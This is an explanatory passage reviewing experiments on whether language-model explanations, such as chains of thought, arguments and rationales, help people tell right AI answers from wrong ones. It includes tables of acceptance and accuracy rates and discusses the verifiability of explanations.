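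Reading arguments for and against a claim doesn't help much if the reader can't tell which one is true. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in all-time wins. ChatGPT repeated this rank when arguing for the claim and gave the correct rank, fifth, when arguing against it. Some participants believed the false argument.

### Experiments with newer models

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found a similar risk in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including wrong ones. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent.

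Another 2025 experiment, by Mark Steyvers and others, found that people overestimated language models' accuracy when they saw the models' default explanations. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites this result and compares several kinds of explanation on questions that people couldn't easily check. High-school graduates judged answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each saw four right and four wrong answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

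| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing else** | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| **The model's full chain of thought** | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| **A summary of the chain of thought** | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| **An argument for the answer** | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| **Arguments for and against** | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted many more right answers after reading a chain of thought, but almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points. With 25 people per group, that is about four judgements out of 100, which could easily be chance. The seven-point fall with arguments on both sides could also be chance. These figures support only half of the paper's conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether they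 are right or wrong.

After each question, they also asked people whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the chains of thought. DeepSeek-V3 had written the one-sided arguments after a different model, DeepSeek-R1, had answered the question. A chain of thought isn't a reliable record of how a model decides, but it does come from the process that produced the answer. People found an explanation of the task more helpful for understanding the model, probably because it was easier to follow.

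Arguments for both answers may still be useful. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), when a language model's own guess was wrong, people who saw its arguments for both possible answers were more accurate than people who saw none. But this result came from an exploratory analysis, and the experiment found no evidence that people working with the model were more accurate than the model alone.

The most favourable result for task explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They returned to LSAT questions, this time with ChatGPT-5 as the AI, and chose ten questions of which it had got four wrong. The 80 participants, all university students, saw its answer alone or with one kind of help:

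| What people saw with the answer | Agreed when ChatGPT was right | Recovered when ChatGPT was wrong | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing else** | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| **ChatGPT's explanation** | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| **An expert's explanation** | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| **The probability of each option** | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

ChatGPT's explanations increased agreement with its right answers and also helped people find the right answer when ChatGPT was wrong. If the explanations had only been persuasive, people should have found the right answer less often when ChatGPT was wrong. The experts' explanations, taken from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, were less helpful. They were very short, so ChatGPT's may have helped more by giving readers more information, but the comparison didn't test this.

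Each group had only 20 people. The paper also gives the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, so one of the two may be a copying error. The advantage in accuracy is large, though. Even with ChatGPT's explanations, people failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

Written explanations helped much less with visual puzzles, in which people found the missing picture in a pattern. In one of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 students answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw a written explanation or a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the answer and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. In a separate experiment, people who read explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 16% of its mistakes, compared with 37.5% for people who saw another model's probabilities. This difference wasn't statistically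 significant.

The two tasks used different models, so the type of puzzle may not be the only cause. But an argument in words is easier to compare with another argument in words than with a grid of shapes.

### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help when they let people verify an answer could account for much of this pattern. It is also the best argument for using task explanations in decisions, because it doesn't require the explanation to be faithful to the model. They also expect an explanation to help when it verifies only part of the answer, such as one that highlights 90% of the path through a maze, because finding the rest takes little effort.

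Reviewers examined 29 experimental results to see when a person and an AI together outperformed both the person and the AI alone. The team did better than either alone in all five cases where the reviewers judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answers. It failed to do so in 21 of the other 24. In the remaining three, the team succeeded with explanations but also when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores, so the explanations may have added nothing.

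Fok and Weld decided which explanations let people verify an answer after the studies were finished, so knowing the results could have influenced their decisions. They classed the LSAT explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiment as not allowing verification, yet people did much better with ChatGPT's explanations of the same kind of question. The theory needs a test in which researchers measure how easily people can check each explanation before finding out whether it helps.

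The results for clickable sources do fit the theory. A source gives people something to check an answer against, while a fluent paragraph may only restate the answer. People took longer to read the Wikipedia passages than ChatGPT's explanations, but the passages didn't make them less accurate when ChatGPT was wrong.

### How often a machine's rationale helps people answer

Whether people can check an explanation depends on what it contains. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people answer each question before and after seeing a language model's rationale. They used multiple-choice science questions and yes-or-no questions that require several facts. They avoided natural language inference and CommonsenseQA because people were already better than models at those tasks and had little to learn from a rationale.

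A rationale counted as useful if people were wrong before reading it and right afterwards, and as not useful if they were wrong afterwards. If people were right both times, it was impossible to tell whether the rationale had helped.

| | Yes-or-no questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Useful** | 18% | 15% |
| **Not useful** | 35% | 55% |
| **Impossible to say** | 47% | 30% |

The "not useful" group combines people the rationale misled with people who were wrong from the start, so these figures don't show whether the rationales raised accuracy overall. The models were also old and weak, and the best got only 67% of the yes-or-no questions right.

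Some rationales helped by giving people something to check. One question was whether the economist Alan Greenspan has lived through at least a baker's dozen (13) of American presidents. The rationale gave Greenspan's birth year and listed 14 presidents, so readers could count them.

Other explanations worked even though they were wrong. Asked whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a model wrote that the movement began in the late 1600s and that Capone was born in 1888. The movement began in the early twentieth century, but the false date still led people to the right answer, "yes". This explanation would score well on a test that counts only right answers.

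Similarity to human rationales hardly predicted which machine rationales were useful. The association was about 0.04 for the yes-or-no questions and 0.06 for the science questions, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. At least when a program measures the similarity, human rationales are therefore a poor standard for grading explanations, even when the goal is to help people with the task.

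A better sign of a useful rationale was whether it helped with related questions. For example, a rationale about vitamin C and acidic fruit can help someone answer a new question about oranges. Joshi and colleagues found that useful rationales also helped people with related questions, while rationales that weren't useful could mislead them. When the researchers rewarded a model for rationales that helped another language model with such questions, it produced 2% more useful rationales and 4% fewer misleading ones.

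### Flawed explanations as warnings

A visibly bad explanation can also help catch a wrong answer. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) checked whether the facts in a model's explanations matched the text it had been given. They tested InstructGPT, an earlier model related to ChatGPT, on two kinds of question. The first were simple puzzles that gave statements such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", then asked who hangs out with a student. The second were questions about Wikipedia passages, some of which the dataset's creators had altered to mislead models.

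The percentages they report for 250 questions of each kind work out to these counts:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Puzzles, facts accurate** | 120 | 9 |
| **Puzzles, facts inaccurate** | 17 | 104 |
| **Wikipedia, facts accurate** | 152 | 47 |
| **Wikipedia, facts inaccurate** | 3 | 48 |

When the explanation contained an inaccurate fact, the answer was wrong 86% of the time for the puzzles and 94% for the Wikipedia questions. A simple program went through InstructGPT's five most likely answers to each puzzle and rejected any whose explanation contained an inaccurate fact. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

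In Si and colleagues' experiment, when people who read ChatGPT's explanation avoided its mistake, the most common reason was that the explanation contradicted itself (about 41% of cases). For example, ChatGPT called it false that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Readers needed no outside knowledge to see that these details supported the claim.

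Palod and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. People accepted 87% of DeepSeek-R1's answers when they found its chain of thought helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgements were correct more often when they found it unhelpful (67% versus 56%). The model may have written less clearly when it had difficulty with a problem. If so, rewriting its reasoning as a smooth explanation could remove a useful sign that the answer might be wrong.

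### When the reason sounds right and the answer is wrong

A warning is useful only if the reader can detect it. In Ye and Durrett's tests, a program or the researchers compared each explanation with the text. An ordinary user may not have the text or the time to check it. For one Wikipedia question, InstructGPT wrote that a Japanese comic had 64 chapters, which looks normal unless the reader finds the passage that gives the number as 24.

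Of the 95 wrong answers to the Wikipedia questions, 47 came with accurate facts, so someone who checked only the facts would have missed about half of the errors. Some of these errors are still easy to catch. When asked whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older, InstructGPT correctly gave their birth years as 1835 and 1808, then answered "George Atzerodt", which a reader can see is wrong by comparing the two years.

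Wrong answers are harder to catch when the reasons given support them. Ye and Durrett also tested InstructGPT on e-SNLI, where about 99% of its explanations supported its label but only 62% of its labels were right, so nearly every wrong label came with a reason that fitted it. These explanations often relied on common sense, such as whether a woman walking near a toddler must be his grandmother, so readers couldn't check them by looking up facts.

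Fok and Weld cite work by Laughlin and Adamopoulos on when one member of a group can convince the others of a correct answer, which suggests what readers need to catch a wrong one. The members must share a language or a system of mathematics and have enough information to solve the problem. Those who can't solve it must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the solver must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. Simple arithmetic often meets these conditions, but predicting whether a defendant will reoffend doesn't, because nobody can check a prediction about the future against the facts in the file.

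Rejecting answers with bad explanations also means rejecting some right answers. In the puzzles, 17 of InstructGPT's 137 right answers had explanations with inaccurate facts. Fok and Weld add that a reader who suspects the explanation but keeps an open mind about the answer has to solve the problem from scratch, so the AI has saved them no time.
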